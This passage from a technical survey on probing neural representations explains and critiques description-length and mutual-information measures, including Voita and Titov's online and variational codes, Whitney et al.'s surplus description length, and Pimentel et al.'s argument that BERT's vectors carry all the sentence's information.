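This interpretation is intuitive, but the bits in an online message encode only labels, not weights. Yang and colleagues therefore call it a heuristic, which they partially justify. They proved that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is at least the description length of the trained weights under the distribution of weights that training produces.

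### A worked example of the online code

Suppose that Alice has 1,000 labels from four classes and the blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The uniform code uses 2 bits per label, or 2,000 bits in total. The table compares two invented representations, one with a clear structure and one from which a probe can learn the labels only slowly.

| Labels sent | Clear structure: bits per label | Clear structure: total | Weak structure: bits per label | Weak structure: total |
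|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 0.8 | 80 | 1.9 | 190 |
| 201–400 | 0.4 | 80 | 1.6 | 320 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 1.0 | 600 |
| All | – | 480 | – | 1,310 |

The compression is about 4.2 for the clear structure and 1.5 for the weak one. Suppose that after training on all 1,000 labels, both probes fit them equally well, with a loss of 0.2 bits per label. Sending the labels would then take 200 bits in either case if Bob had the final probe. By Voita and Titov's method, describing the probe takes 280 bits for the clear structure and 1,110 for the weak one.

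The online codelength depends on both how quickly a probe learns and how well it finally performs. Voita and Titov relate it to the area under a learning curve, which plots a probe's accuracy against the number of training examples. Zhang and Bowman compared three points on such a curve, while the online code combines many points into one number.

### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov returned to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, in which the control task gives each word type a fixed random tag. They used the default MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout, one of the least selective probes in the original study. The training data had 950,028 tags. The table gives accuracies in per cent and codelengths in kilobits.

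| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Variational: real | Variational: control | Online: real | Online: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

With 45 tags, the uniform code takes 950,028 × log₂ 45 bits, or about 5.22 million. Voita and Titov's figures are consistent if a kilobit is 1,024 bits, which makes this 5,095 kilobits. The online code for real tags at layer 1 takes 96 kilobits, so the compression is about 53. Each real tag takes roughly a tenth of a bit, compared with more than half a bit for each control tag.

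At layers 1 and 2, the control tags take five to seven times as many bits as the real ones, although the probe's accuracy on them is only 6 to 8 points lower. At layer 0 the ratio is about 1.6 for the variational code and 1.7 for the online code, although Voita and Titov write that control codes are at least twice as long throughout.

The most striking result is at layer 0, where the probe is more accurate on the random control tags than on the real ones. Layer 0 depends only on a word's spelling, which completely determines its control tag but not its real one, so the control tags are more predictable from it. Mutual information would be higher for the control tags for the same reason. Voita and Titov conclude that description length is correct here and accuracy is not, but this assumes that a good measure should always give the real task the better score.

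The codelength differs because it also reflects how hard the tags are to learn. A probe has to learn each word's control tag separately, whereas real tags follow patterns that carry over from one word to another. For example, many adverbs end in "-ly". The result is good evidence that codelength can detect this kind of regularity, but it doesn't show that accuracy is a faulty measure of how often a probe predicts the correct tag.

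Codelength and selectivity also rank ELMo's layers differently. Hewitt and Liang's probes were more selective on layer 2, mainly because they were worse at memorising words from it. But the code for the real tags is about 17 per cent shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2 with either coding method. Voita and Titov measure the real task directly, so a layer doesn't score better for making the control task harder. If they had subtracted the real codelength from the control codelength, layer 2 would have scored higher, as it did for selectivity.

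The variational code shows how much of the probe each task needed. Voita and Titov started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and training removed the units that took more bits to describe than they saved in encoding the labels. The table lists how many inputs and hidden units remained for each task.

| ELMo layer | Task | Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
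|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 406 | 33 | 49 |
| 0 | Control | 427 | 214 | 137 |
| 1 | Real | 664 | 55 | 35 |
| 1 | Control | 824 | 272 | 260 |
| 2 | Real | 750 | 75 | 41 |
| 2 | Control | 815 | 308 | 481 |

At layer 1, the network left after training on real tags has room for about 40,000 weights, slightly fewer than Hewitt and Liang's linear probe. The network left after training on control tags has room for about 307,000. Hewitt and Liang had found by trial and error that a narrow hidden layer was enough for real tags, whereas here training produced a narrow layer without a search.

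Even so, the online code compresses the control tags at layer 1 almost tenfold. This is possible because each word keeps the same tag every time it appears. Blier and Ollivier showed that if every label were instead an independent random draw from *K* equally likely classes, the chance that any code saves more than δ + 1 bits over the uniform code would be at most 2^(−δ). The chance of saving more than 11 bits, for example, would be below one in a thousand.

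Shuffled labels lack this regularity. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) used the online code to test whether networks trained to inflect words had learned the features of speech sounds, such as voicing. When they shuffled the feature labels, compression stayed below 1.0, which means the code was longer than the uniform code. A probe can do worse than uniform guessing when it learns accidental patterns and then gives the correct labels low probabilities.

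### How stable the measure is

Voita and Titov repeated the control-task experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units each. At layer 0, the two probes with 50 units per layer were more accurate on the real tags, and the other eight were more accurate on the control task. With every probe, both codes were shorter for the real tags than for the control labels.

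The codelength of the real tags also changed little across the ten probes. At layer 1 it ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits with the online code and from 82 to 85 with the variational code.

The control codelengths were much less stable, a difference Voita and Titov leave out when they summarise the results as stable. At layer 1, the online code for the control tags ranged from 477 kilobits for a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to 790 kilobits for a probe with one of 50 units. A small probe has trouble memorising thousands of arbitrary tags, so its errors make the message longer. The probe's size doesn't change which task has the longer code, but it does change the gap between them, much as it changes selectivity.

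Voita and Titov also varied the random seed, which sets a probe's starting weights. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48 per cent on layer 1 and 97.31 on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38 on layer 1 and 97.48 on layer 2, which reversed their order. Layer 1 had the shorter code by a clear margin with all five seeds. This consistency is a practical advantage when comparing layers whose accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point.

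### Trained and random versions of ELMo

Voita and Titov's other main experiment compared ELMo with a partly random copy. The copy kept the trained, spelling-based layer 0 but had random matrices in place of the weights above it. They probed both networks on seven tasks. These included part-of-speech tags, dependency labels and five others:

- **Constituents:** the type of a phrase, such as a noun phrase.
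- **Entities:** the type of thing a name refers to, such as a person or place.
- **Semantic roles:** the part that a phrase plays in an event, such as its agent.
- **Coreference:** whether two expressions refer to the same thing.
- **Relations:** how two nouns are connected, such as an instrument and its user.

The probe received only the vectors of the relevant words or phrases, which it pooled and passed to an MLP. The table gives accuracy in per cent and codelength in kilobits at layer 1, with the online codelength at layer 0 for comparison.

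| Task | Accuracy: trained | Accuracy: random | Online: layer 0 | Online: trained | Online: random | Variational: trained | Variational: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 | 209 | 273 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 | 603 | 877 |
| Dependency labels | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 | 80 | 103 |
| Entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 40 | 27 | 35 | 27 | 34 |
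| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 212 | 365 | 228 | 306 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 | 50.3 | 54.5 |
| Relations | 75.2 | 69.1 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 8.0 | 9.7 |

At this layer, the trained network has the shorter code on every task. The random network's online code is 27 to 90 per cent longer. Voita and Titov present this as a clear difference that accuracy does not reflect.

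But accuracy also favours the trained network on all seven tasks, and the differences look small partly because most of the scores are close to 100. In part-of-speech tagging, the error rate nearly doubles, from 2.2 per cent on the trained network to 4.3 per cent on the random one, while the online codelength grows by 53 per cent. The error rate also grows proportionally more than the online codelength on dependency labels, semantic roles and coreference. So this experiment is weaker evidence for description length than the control-task experiment, where accuracy and codelength ranked the tasks differently.

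The pruned probes are also similar in size for the trained network and the randomly initialized network. For part-of-speech tags at layer 1, training left the probe with hidden layers of 42 and 172 units on the trained network, and 50 and 228 on the random one. For entities, it left 16 and 35 units on the trained network, and 18 and 36 on the random one. By contrast, random tags had required a much bigger probe than real tags.

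Voita and Titov draw two further conclusions that their results only partly support. They write that even a random network's contextual vectors are better than layer 0. In coreference, however, the online code is longer for the random network (65 kilobits) than for layer 0 (60 kilobits). They also write that the random network gains less than half as much from context as the trained one. If the gain is the increase in compression over layer 0, this is true of all seven tasks at layer 1 with the online code, but with the variational code it isn't true of part-of-speech tags or dependency labels.

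Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, offered another explanation for the high accuracy of random networks. They argued that many test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can get them right from memory. They removed these items from 17 datasets and compared the language models BERT and RoBERTa with random copies of each.

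On part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank, a linear probe then scored 83.3 per cent on BERT and 24.8 per cent on its random copy, while an MLP scored 84.3 per cent and 48.8 per cent. Ordinary accuracy could distinguish trained networks from random ones after all, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that description length might be unnecessary for large datasets.

Their filter leaves only about 1,600 of the tagging test's 56,684 words, though, because by their count a probe could label the other 97 per cent from memory. The remaining words are unlikely to be typical. The filter also did not work on every task. On deciding whether two words from the Penn Treebank were linked in the grammatical tree, the linear probe scored 63.9 per cent on RoBERTa and 64.2 per cent on the random copy.

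Ray Choudhury and Kalra also made a theoretical objection. For a regular family of models with *p* parameters and a large number *n* of examples, the cost of the model is approximately

(*p*/2) log₂ *n*.

This formula doesn't depend on the representation, so two representations probed with the same family should have the same model cost. But it is unreliable for Voita and Titov's probes. Their default tagging probe has more than twice as many weights as training labels, and Blier and Ollivier had already warned that neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions. The objection is more relevant to a small linear probe with plenty of data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say they do not intend a general criticism of description-length probes.

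### Where the two codes disagree

Voita and Titov report that the variational and online codes agree, and advise researchers to choose between them on practical grounds. The online code works with an ordinary probe, while the variational code needs a special one but shows how large a probe the task requires. The codes do agree in the control-task experiment and in most of the comparisons on seven tasks. This table lists three exceptions.

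| Task | Representation | Accuracy | Variational | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Trained, layer 2 | 92.2 | 56.8 | 55 |
| Coreference | Random, layer 2 | 90.4 | 54.3 | 65 |
| Entities | Trained, layer 1 | 95.0 | 27 | 27 |
| Entities | Trained, layer 2 | 95.3 | 30 | 26 |
| Relations | Trained, layer 1 | 75.2 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Relations | Trained, layer 2 | 77.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |

For coreference at layer 2, the variational code is slightly shorter for the random network, while the online code is clearly shorter for the trained one. For entities and relations, the variational code is shorter for layer 1, and the online code is slightly shorter for layer 2. Voita and Titov's statement that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all tasks is therefore true only of the variational code. In all three cases, accuracy gives the same ranking as the online code.

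The longer codes for ELMo's layer 2 may reflect a variational probe that had trouble learning from that layer, rather than weaker structure in the layer itself. In each case, variational training lowered accuracy more on layer 2 than on the representation compared with it. On coreference, the variational probe scored 90.3 per cent on the trained layer 2, about two points below the ordinary probe, but it lost nothing on the random layer. On relations, it lost 5.4 points at layer 2 and 4.1 at layer 1. On entities, it lost 0.4 points at layer 2 and almost nothing at layer 1. Voita and Titov do not discuss these cases.

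Earlier work gave more reason to expect disagreement. Blier and Ollivier had compared the two codes on classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows their best codelengths in kilobits.

| Dataset | Uniform | Variational | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 22.2 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 166 | 89.0 | 45.3 |

(Blier and Ollivier's text gives 24.1 rather than 22.2 for the variational code on MNIST.) The online code was about five times shorter than the variational code on the MNIST digits and half as long on the photographs. This surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training explicitly minimises its own codelength and online training does not. The networks with the best variational codes were also small and not very accurate.

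They suggested several explanations. Training might have failed to find the best β. The distributions they allowed, in which the uncertainty about each weight is independent of the others, might have been too simple. Or the exact Bayesian code, which the variational code approximates from above, might have been longer than the online one. They thought the prior was an unlikely cause, since several Gaussian priors gave similar results.

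With an online code, a large network may overfit the first few blocks and use more bits to send them than the uniform code would. It then needs many more labels to make up for the loss. On the photographs, one network needed fewer bits than the uniform code for each new label after about 1,000 labels, but its total number of bits did not fall below the uniform code's until 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced this loss by letting Alice switch between models as the data grew.

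In Voita and Titov's tagging experiment, by contrast, the variational code was slightly shorter than the online code at every layer. They speculated that Blier and Ollivier had used a less suitable variational method. The tasks also differed. A shallow probe on a language model's vectors has much less to learn than a deep network trained on pixels, and the tagging data had about 16 times as many labels as MNIST. Voita and Titov did not test these explanations separately, so their results show that the two codes can agree but don't establish that they generally do.

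### Description length in recent work

Researchers still use both codes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used the variational code to study how much training outcomes depend on chance. They examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their random starting weights and in how the training text was arranged. Linear probes predicted seven properties, including parts of speech, names and sentiment, from a weighted mixture of all the layers.

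Like Voita and Titov, van der Wal and colleagues compared the codelengths with those for randomly initialised networks. Compression began to improve after about 1,000 training steps and levelled off at around 10,000, out of 143,000. The pattern was similar across runs. For grammatical tasks, models of all sizes ended with similar codelengths relative to the random baseline. For names and sentiment, the models above 100 million parameters did 5 to 10 percentage points better. Because the probes mixed the layers together, these results can't show which layer holds a property.

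Researchers have also applied the online code to data other than hidden representations. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested methods that highlight the words supposedly responsible for a model's answer. They trained a small classifier on the highlighting scores to predict whether the model had answered from the supplied text or from what it had learned in training. They also measured mutual information, but worried that their estimates would overfit, so they added the online codelength to account for the classifier's complexity. The two measures showed similar trends.

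## How description length depends on the amount of data and the prior: Whitney et al., 2020

Voita and Titov's online codelength combines many points on a learning curve into one number. How much of the curve it covers depends on the number of labels available. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that adding labels can change which representation has the shorter code. They proposed two measures that don't depend on the dataset's size.

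### The loss-data curve

A loss-data curve plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples. Let *L*(*n*) be the expected cross-entropy of a probe trained on *n* examples. Whitney and colleagues describe both the older measures and their own in terms of this curve.

| Measure | Corresponding part of the curve |
|---|---|
| Loss (or accuracy) with *n* examples | Height at *n* |
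| Mutual information | Height as *n* goes to infinity, subtracted from the entropy of the label |
| Online codelength | Area under the curve up to *n* |
| Surplus description length | Area between the curve and a horizontal line at the tolerated loss |
| ε sample complexity | Number of examples at which the curve reaches that line |

The entry for mutual information applies when the probe is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities. The entry for codelength applies when Alice and Bob retrain after every label. Voita and Titov retrained after each block instead, which approximates the area with a step function.

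A probe's expected loss can't fall below the conditional entropy *H*(*T* | *R*), so the expected online codelength is at least

*n* × *H*(*T* | *R*).

If the representation leaves any uncertainty about the labels, this minimum grows without bound as labels are added. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.1 bits per label and learning the task takes an extra 5,000 bits. With 10,000 labels, the code takes about 6,000 bits, mostly for learning the task. With a million labels, it takes about 105,000 bits, nearly all due to uncertainty that no probe could remove.

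### The parity example

Whitney and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented task. Each input is a string of random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd or even. The probe has to learn which positions count. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a single bit that gives the correct label but is flipped at random some of the time.

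Suppose the string has 100 bits and the flip rate is 10 per cent. A probe with this rate built in can predict from the noisy label with 90 per cent accuracy, but no better. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits, as in the earlier example of nouns and verbs, so each label takes 0.469 bits to encode, however many came before it.

With the raw string, each labelled example gives one equation in 100 unknowns, each recording whether a given position counts. A label takes 1 bit to encode unless it follows from the earlier equations, in which case it takes 0. The probe can solve for the rule exactly once it has 100 independent equations, which takes about 102 random examples on average. The total description length then stays at 100 bits.

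| Labels sent | Noisy label: accuracy | Noisy label: total bits | Raw string: accuracy | Raw string: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 23 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 90% | 47 | 81% | 99 |
| 150 | 90% | 70 | 100% | 100 |
| 213 | 90% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 469 | 100% | 100 |

The noisy label has the shorter code up to about 213 labelled examples, and the raw string has the shorter one after that. The raw string overtakes the noisy label in accuracy much earlier, at around 102 examples, so the two measures disagree at 150. Mutual information is 0.53 bits for the noisy label and 1 bit for the raw string whatever the size of the dataset, so it favours the raw string even for someone with only 50 examples, who can't yet use it.

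Astrach and Pinter report compression rather than codelength so that they can compare datasets of different sizes, but the ranking can still change with dataset size. In the parity example, compression is 2.1 for the noisy label at every size, while for the raw string it rises from 1 with 50 labels to 10 with 1,000.

### Surplus description length and ε sample complexity

To remove the dependence on dataset size, Whitney and colleagues ask the researcher to choose a tolerated loss, ε. They then measure how much it costs to train a probe that reaches it. Surplus description length, or SDL, is

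Σ max(0, *L*(*n*) − ε),

where the sum runs over every *n* from 1 to infinity. It counts only the part of each label's cost that exceeds the tolerance. The ε sample complexity is the smallest *n* for which *L*(*n*) ≤ ε. If more data never makes the probe worse, as Whitney and colleagues assume, SDL stops growing at that point. If the data run out first, their program reports that its figures are only lower bounds.

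In the parity example, the ranking depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the noisy label meets it immediately and has an SDL of zero, while the raw string needs about 100 examples and has an SDL of about 49 bits. With a tolerance of 0.2 bits, the raw string needs about 102 examples and has an SDL of about 79 bits, while the noisy label's SDL is infinite because its loss never falls to 0.2 bits.

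Whitney and colleagues consider an explicit choice of tolerance better than one implicit in the size of a dataset. This is convincing for an engineer, who may know that a system needs to be 95 per cent accurate, but someone asking what a network encodes has no such target. For research, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the tolerance, ε. They also recommend that everyone use the same task and probing algorithm.

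### Experiments on digits and parts of speech

Whitney and colleagues tested the measures on handwritten digits from MNIST and on the part-of-speech task that Voita and Titov had used. For the digits, they compared three representations:

- **Photo features:** the last hidden layer of a network trained to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs.
- **Pixels:** the raw image.
- **Autoencoder:** eight numbers from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits.

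Whitney et al. compared how well ELMo's three layers served for predicting parts of speech. All the probes were MLPs with two hidden layers. The table gives loss, codelength and SDL in nats (about 1.44 bits each). SDL is computed with a tolerance of 0.1, and > marks a lower bound.

| Representation | Labels | Loss | Codelength | SDL | Sample complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo features | 60 | 0.88 | 123 | >117 | >60 |
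| Pixels | 60 | 1.54 | 147 | >141 | >60 |
| Autoencoder | 60 | 0.70 | 94 | >88 | >60 |
| Photo features | 31,936 | 0.05 | 2,165 | 261 | 3,395 |
| Pixels | 31,936 | 0.10 | 5,002 | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 31,936 | 0.13 | 4,898 | >1,705 | >31,936 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 461 | 0.75 | 885 | >479 | >461 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 461 | 0.74 | 1,009 | >529 | >461 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 461 | 0.87 | 1,018 | >562 | >461 |
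| ELMo layer 0 | 474,838 | 0.17 | 92,403 | >40,883 | >474,838 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 474,838 | 0.08 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 474,838 | 0.09 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

With 60 digits, the autoencoder has both the lowest loss and the shortest code. With 31,936 digits, the photo features have both, and their code is less than half as long as the autoencoder's. On parts of speech, ELMo's layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels and the longest with 474,838. These reversals happened on ordinary data, unlike the one in the artificial parity example.

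Whitney and colleagues also write that the representation with the lowest validation loss differs between dataset sizes on both tasks. But in the part-of-speech results, layer 1 has the lowest loss at both sizes, though by only 0.01 each time. The only change in ranking is between layers 0 and 2.

When data are scarce, SDL adds little beyond a useful warning that every probe is performing badly, which a plain codelength doesn't show. For 60 digits, each lower bound is the codelength minus 60 × 0.1, so the order is the same as before. The part-of-speech bounds don't follow this rule, which would give 838 rather than 479 for layer 0 with 461 labels.

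With plenty of data, SDL magnifies differences that are smaller in codelength. Layer 2's code is 24 per cent longer than layer 1's, but its SDL is more than two and a half times as large. The tolerance of 0.1 is close to the final losses of 0.08 and 0.09, so a slightly stricter tolerance would have given only a lower bound on layer 2's SDL. Layer 0 would also have met a tolerance of 0.2.

### Other responses to the problem of dataset size

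In 2026, Donoway and colleagues pointed out that SDL, when measured against the best possible loss, requires a number that researchers usually don't know. They replaced it with the test loss of the final trained model:

excess description length = online codelength − *n* × test loss.

A researcher can calculate this measure from an ordinary training run. Donoway and colleagues designed it to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning, and it doesn't rank representations. In the parity example with 1,000 labels, it is 100 bits for the raw string and zero for the noisy label, because the probe has nothing to learn from the noisy label. Donoway and colleagues show that it is also about zero for random labels, which no model can learn to predict.

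Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define information as the reduction in a probe's cross-entropy after it has seen a given amount of data. They report this value as a curve across dataset sizes instead of choosing a single size, which shows where the ranking of two representations reverses. The value can be negative. With very little data, their probes overfitted and predicted labels worse from BERT's vectors than a probe that ignored the representation.

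Some apparent changes in ranking may just be noise. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared how well BERT and GloVe, which gives each word type a fixed vector, predict the tense of a sentence. A test set of 1,024 examples was too small to detect BERT's advantage reliably, but 4,096 were enough. Depending on the pilot data, their formula for planning such studies gave estimates between 158,315 and 4.6 million training examples, although 16,384 turned out to be enough.

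### The prior over the probe's weights

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues objected that description length depends on the prior, the distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance. They argued that even with linear probes, a researcher can "hack" the prior to favour probes that most people would not call simple.

They gave no numerical example, but the single weight used earlier to illustrate the variational code shows the effect. If its distribution after training has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its cost depends on the prior as follows:

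| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Bits for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 72 |

This can also happen by accident. If every number in a representation were ten times smaller, a linear probe would need weights ten times larger to make the same predictions. Under the prior in the middle row, encoding this weight would then take 72 bits instead of 3.3, even though the representation would contain the same information. Whitney and colleagues rescaled their digit representations before probing so that differences in scale would not disrupt learning.

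It is less clear how often the choice of prior changes the result of a real comparison. Pimentel and colleagues did not test this, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still warns that the variational code depends strongly on the prior and on the distributions allowed for the weights. It uses an online code for its own probes.

The online code has no explicit prior, but the training procedure has a similar effect. With a higher learning rate, for example, the first labels may take more bits to encode and the later ones fewer. Researchers also update their probes in different ways. Voita and Titov retrained after each block, while the 2026 work on varied explanations updates its probe on batches of ten examples. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a model of time series, mixes older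 examples into each update. These procedures would probably give different codelengths even on identical data.

### The choice of probe family

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, noted that measuring description length still requires choosing a family of probes. The parity example shows that this choice can affect the result. A linear probe can't learn the rule from the raw string if it involves two or more positions, because no single bit carries any information about the label. Each label then takes at least 1 bit on average, so the noisy label has the shorter code at every dataset size. The reversal at 213 labels occurs only with a probe that can solve the equations.

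Whitney and colleagues acknowledged that their measures have the same weakness, and suggested combining several probing algorithms. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) took a related approach, scoring each probe by its Bayesian evidence, the probability it gives to all the correct labels when averaged over the prior. The negative logarithm of this probability is a codelength. For each representation, they chose the probe and strength of weight decay that gave the highest evidence. Since weight decay amounts to a Gaussian prior, this also selects the prior.

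Across 28 tasks, the best probe varied with the task and the representation. For individual words and pairs of words, it usually had at least one hidden layer. No random representation beat a pretrained one, but this was an easy test because the random vectors contained no information about the words, while Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks preserved a great deal of information about the input.

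Immer and colleagues' method makes the choice of probe less arbitrary, but they still had to decide which probes to consider. They considered linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. In one experiment, they also fitted a separate weight-decay strength for every weight. The evidence doesn't include the bits needed to send Bob these settings, so fitting thousands of them to the labels again raises the concern about tailoring the prior.

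Voita and Titov's ten probe settings are the best evidence that such choices may matter little in practice. In every setting, the online code for the real tags was 19 to 24 kilobits shorter at ELMo's layer 1 than at layer 2, a much bigger difference than changing the setting made at layer 1. This supports ignoring a probe's exact width and depth, but all ten probes were MLPs trained on the same data. The experiment didn't test linear probes, other priors or smaller datasets.

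In Whitney and colleagues' experiments, layer 1 had a shorter code than layer 2 with both 461 and 474,838 labels, although the difference was under 1 per cent with 461. Voita and Titov's ranking of these two layers on part-of-speech tags therefore looks reliable. Their comparison on relations between nouns is more doubtful because it used only 6,851 training labels and the online codes for layers 1 and 2 differed by just 0.2 kilobits.

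## Probing as an estimate of mutual information: Pimentel et al., 2020

Selectivity penalises probes that can memorise, and description length penalises probes that are complex or need many labels. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that such penalties are a mistake if the aim is to measure how much information a representation contains. They defined that amount as the mutual information between the property *T* and the representation *R*. A probe only estimates this quantity, and the estimate improves as the probe gets better at the task, however complex the probe is.

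### A lower bound from any probe

Nobody can calculate the conditional entropy *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities *p*(*t* | *r*). A probe supplies approximate probabilities, *q*(*t* | *r*). Pimentel and colleagues relate the two by multiplying and dividing by *q* inside the logarithm, where E stands for the average over real text:

*H*(*T* | *R*) = −E[log₂ *p*(*t* | *r*)] = −E[log₂ *q*(*t* | *r*)] − E[log₂ (*p*(*t* | *r*) / *q*(*t* | *r*))].

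The first term on the right is the probe's cross-entropy, *H*_q(*T* | *R*). The average in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Rearranging gives

*H*_q(*T* | *R*) = *H*(*T* | *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy can overstate the remaining uncertainty but not understate it. Therefore

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*_q(*T* | *R*).

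In the earlier example of nouns and verbs, the KL error is the 0.17 bits by which the probe's estimate fell short of the true mutual information. A better probe would reduce this error, but its estimate could never exceed the true value.

Pimentel and colleagues sum this up as "bigger probes are better", but their argument supports choosing the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on new text, whatever its size. The bound could fail if the loss were measured on training data, because a large probe could memorise the labels and reach a loss near zero. For each estimate, they therefore trained 50 probes, chose the one with the lowest validation loss and measured its loss on a separate test set.

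McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that the largest lower bound on mutual information that can be guaranteed with high confidence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. This is a serious obstacle when the true value is hundreds of bits. It matters little in Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the label, which was below 4.5 bits in all of them.

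### Whether the probe "learned the task"

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A probe that learns the task from a representation learns *p*(*t* | *r*), which helps it predict the label only if the representation contains information about the label. If the vectors contained no information about parts of speech, the cross-entropy of even a perfect probe on new text would be no lower than *H*(*T*).

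This answer is right if "encodes" means that the information is present. It doesn't settle Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the network had already extracted the tags or the probe learned to do so. Two representations can have the same mutual information with the tags even if only one stores them in a readable form.

### Why BERT's vectors are as informative as the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues then showed how little their own definition can reveal about a network. They used the data-processing inequality, which states that for any function *c*,

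*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)).

Processing can lose information but can't add any, since anyone who has *R* could compute *c*(*R*) too. Let *S* be the sentence and BERT(*S*) the list of vectors that BERT computes from it. The argument has four steps:

1. BERT is a fixed function of the sentence, so *I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)).
2. Assume that every contextual vector is unique, so that no two word tokens in different sentences or positions ever receive the same one. The vectors then determine the sentence, and some function BERT⁻¹ recovers it.
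3. Recovering the sentence is also a form of processing, so *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = *I*(*T*; *S*).
4. Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) = *I*(*T*; *S*).

BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about a word's tag as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, under their definition, it makes no sense to search for syntax in these vectors, because the answer is known in advance.

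The proof applies to any network that gives every token a unique vector, including one with random weights, so the equality is no evidence that BERT learned anything. The proof also undercuts the advice to use the best possible probe, since that probe could recover the sentence from the vectors and run the best available tagger on it. The score would then not depend on BERT's analysis of the sentence.

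The theorem is about a reader who already knows the true probabilities, so it doesn't imply that a realistic probe can learn as much from the raw words as from BERT's vectors, or that all layers are equally useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes the apparent paradox, that processing data never adds information, partly to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Pimentel and Cotterell conceded in 2021 that the earlier analysis had covered only the case of unlimited data, where pretrained vectors would serve no purpose. Hewitt and colleagues concluded from the theorem that mutual information is the wrong target for probing.

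### Is every vector unique?

Pimentel and colleagues call their uniqueness assumption mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so if a network's vectors were random, the chance that two would coincide would be zero. This shows that every sentence could have its own vectors, but not that every sentence does in BERT. Even a network that gave every word the same vector would have just as many possible vectors.

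*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later filled much of this gap, though for another kind of network. It studied decoder-only transformers such as GPT, which compute each word's vector from that word and the words before it. It proved that, with probability one, different prompts produce different vectors at the last token.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues constructed weights that give the two prompts different last vectors, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore almost surely give the prompts different last vectors,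 and a finite number of gradient-descent steps can't make those vectors identical.

They also looked for collisions in six trained models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. The two closest prompts in Llama 3.1 8B were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, both above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

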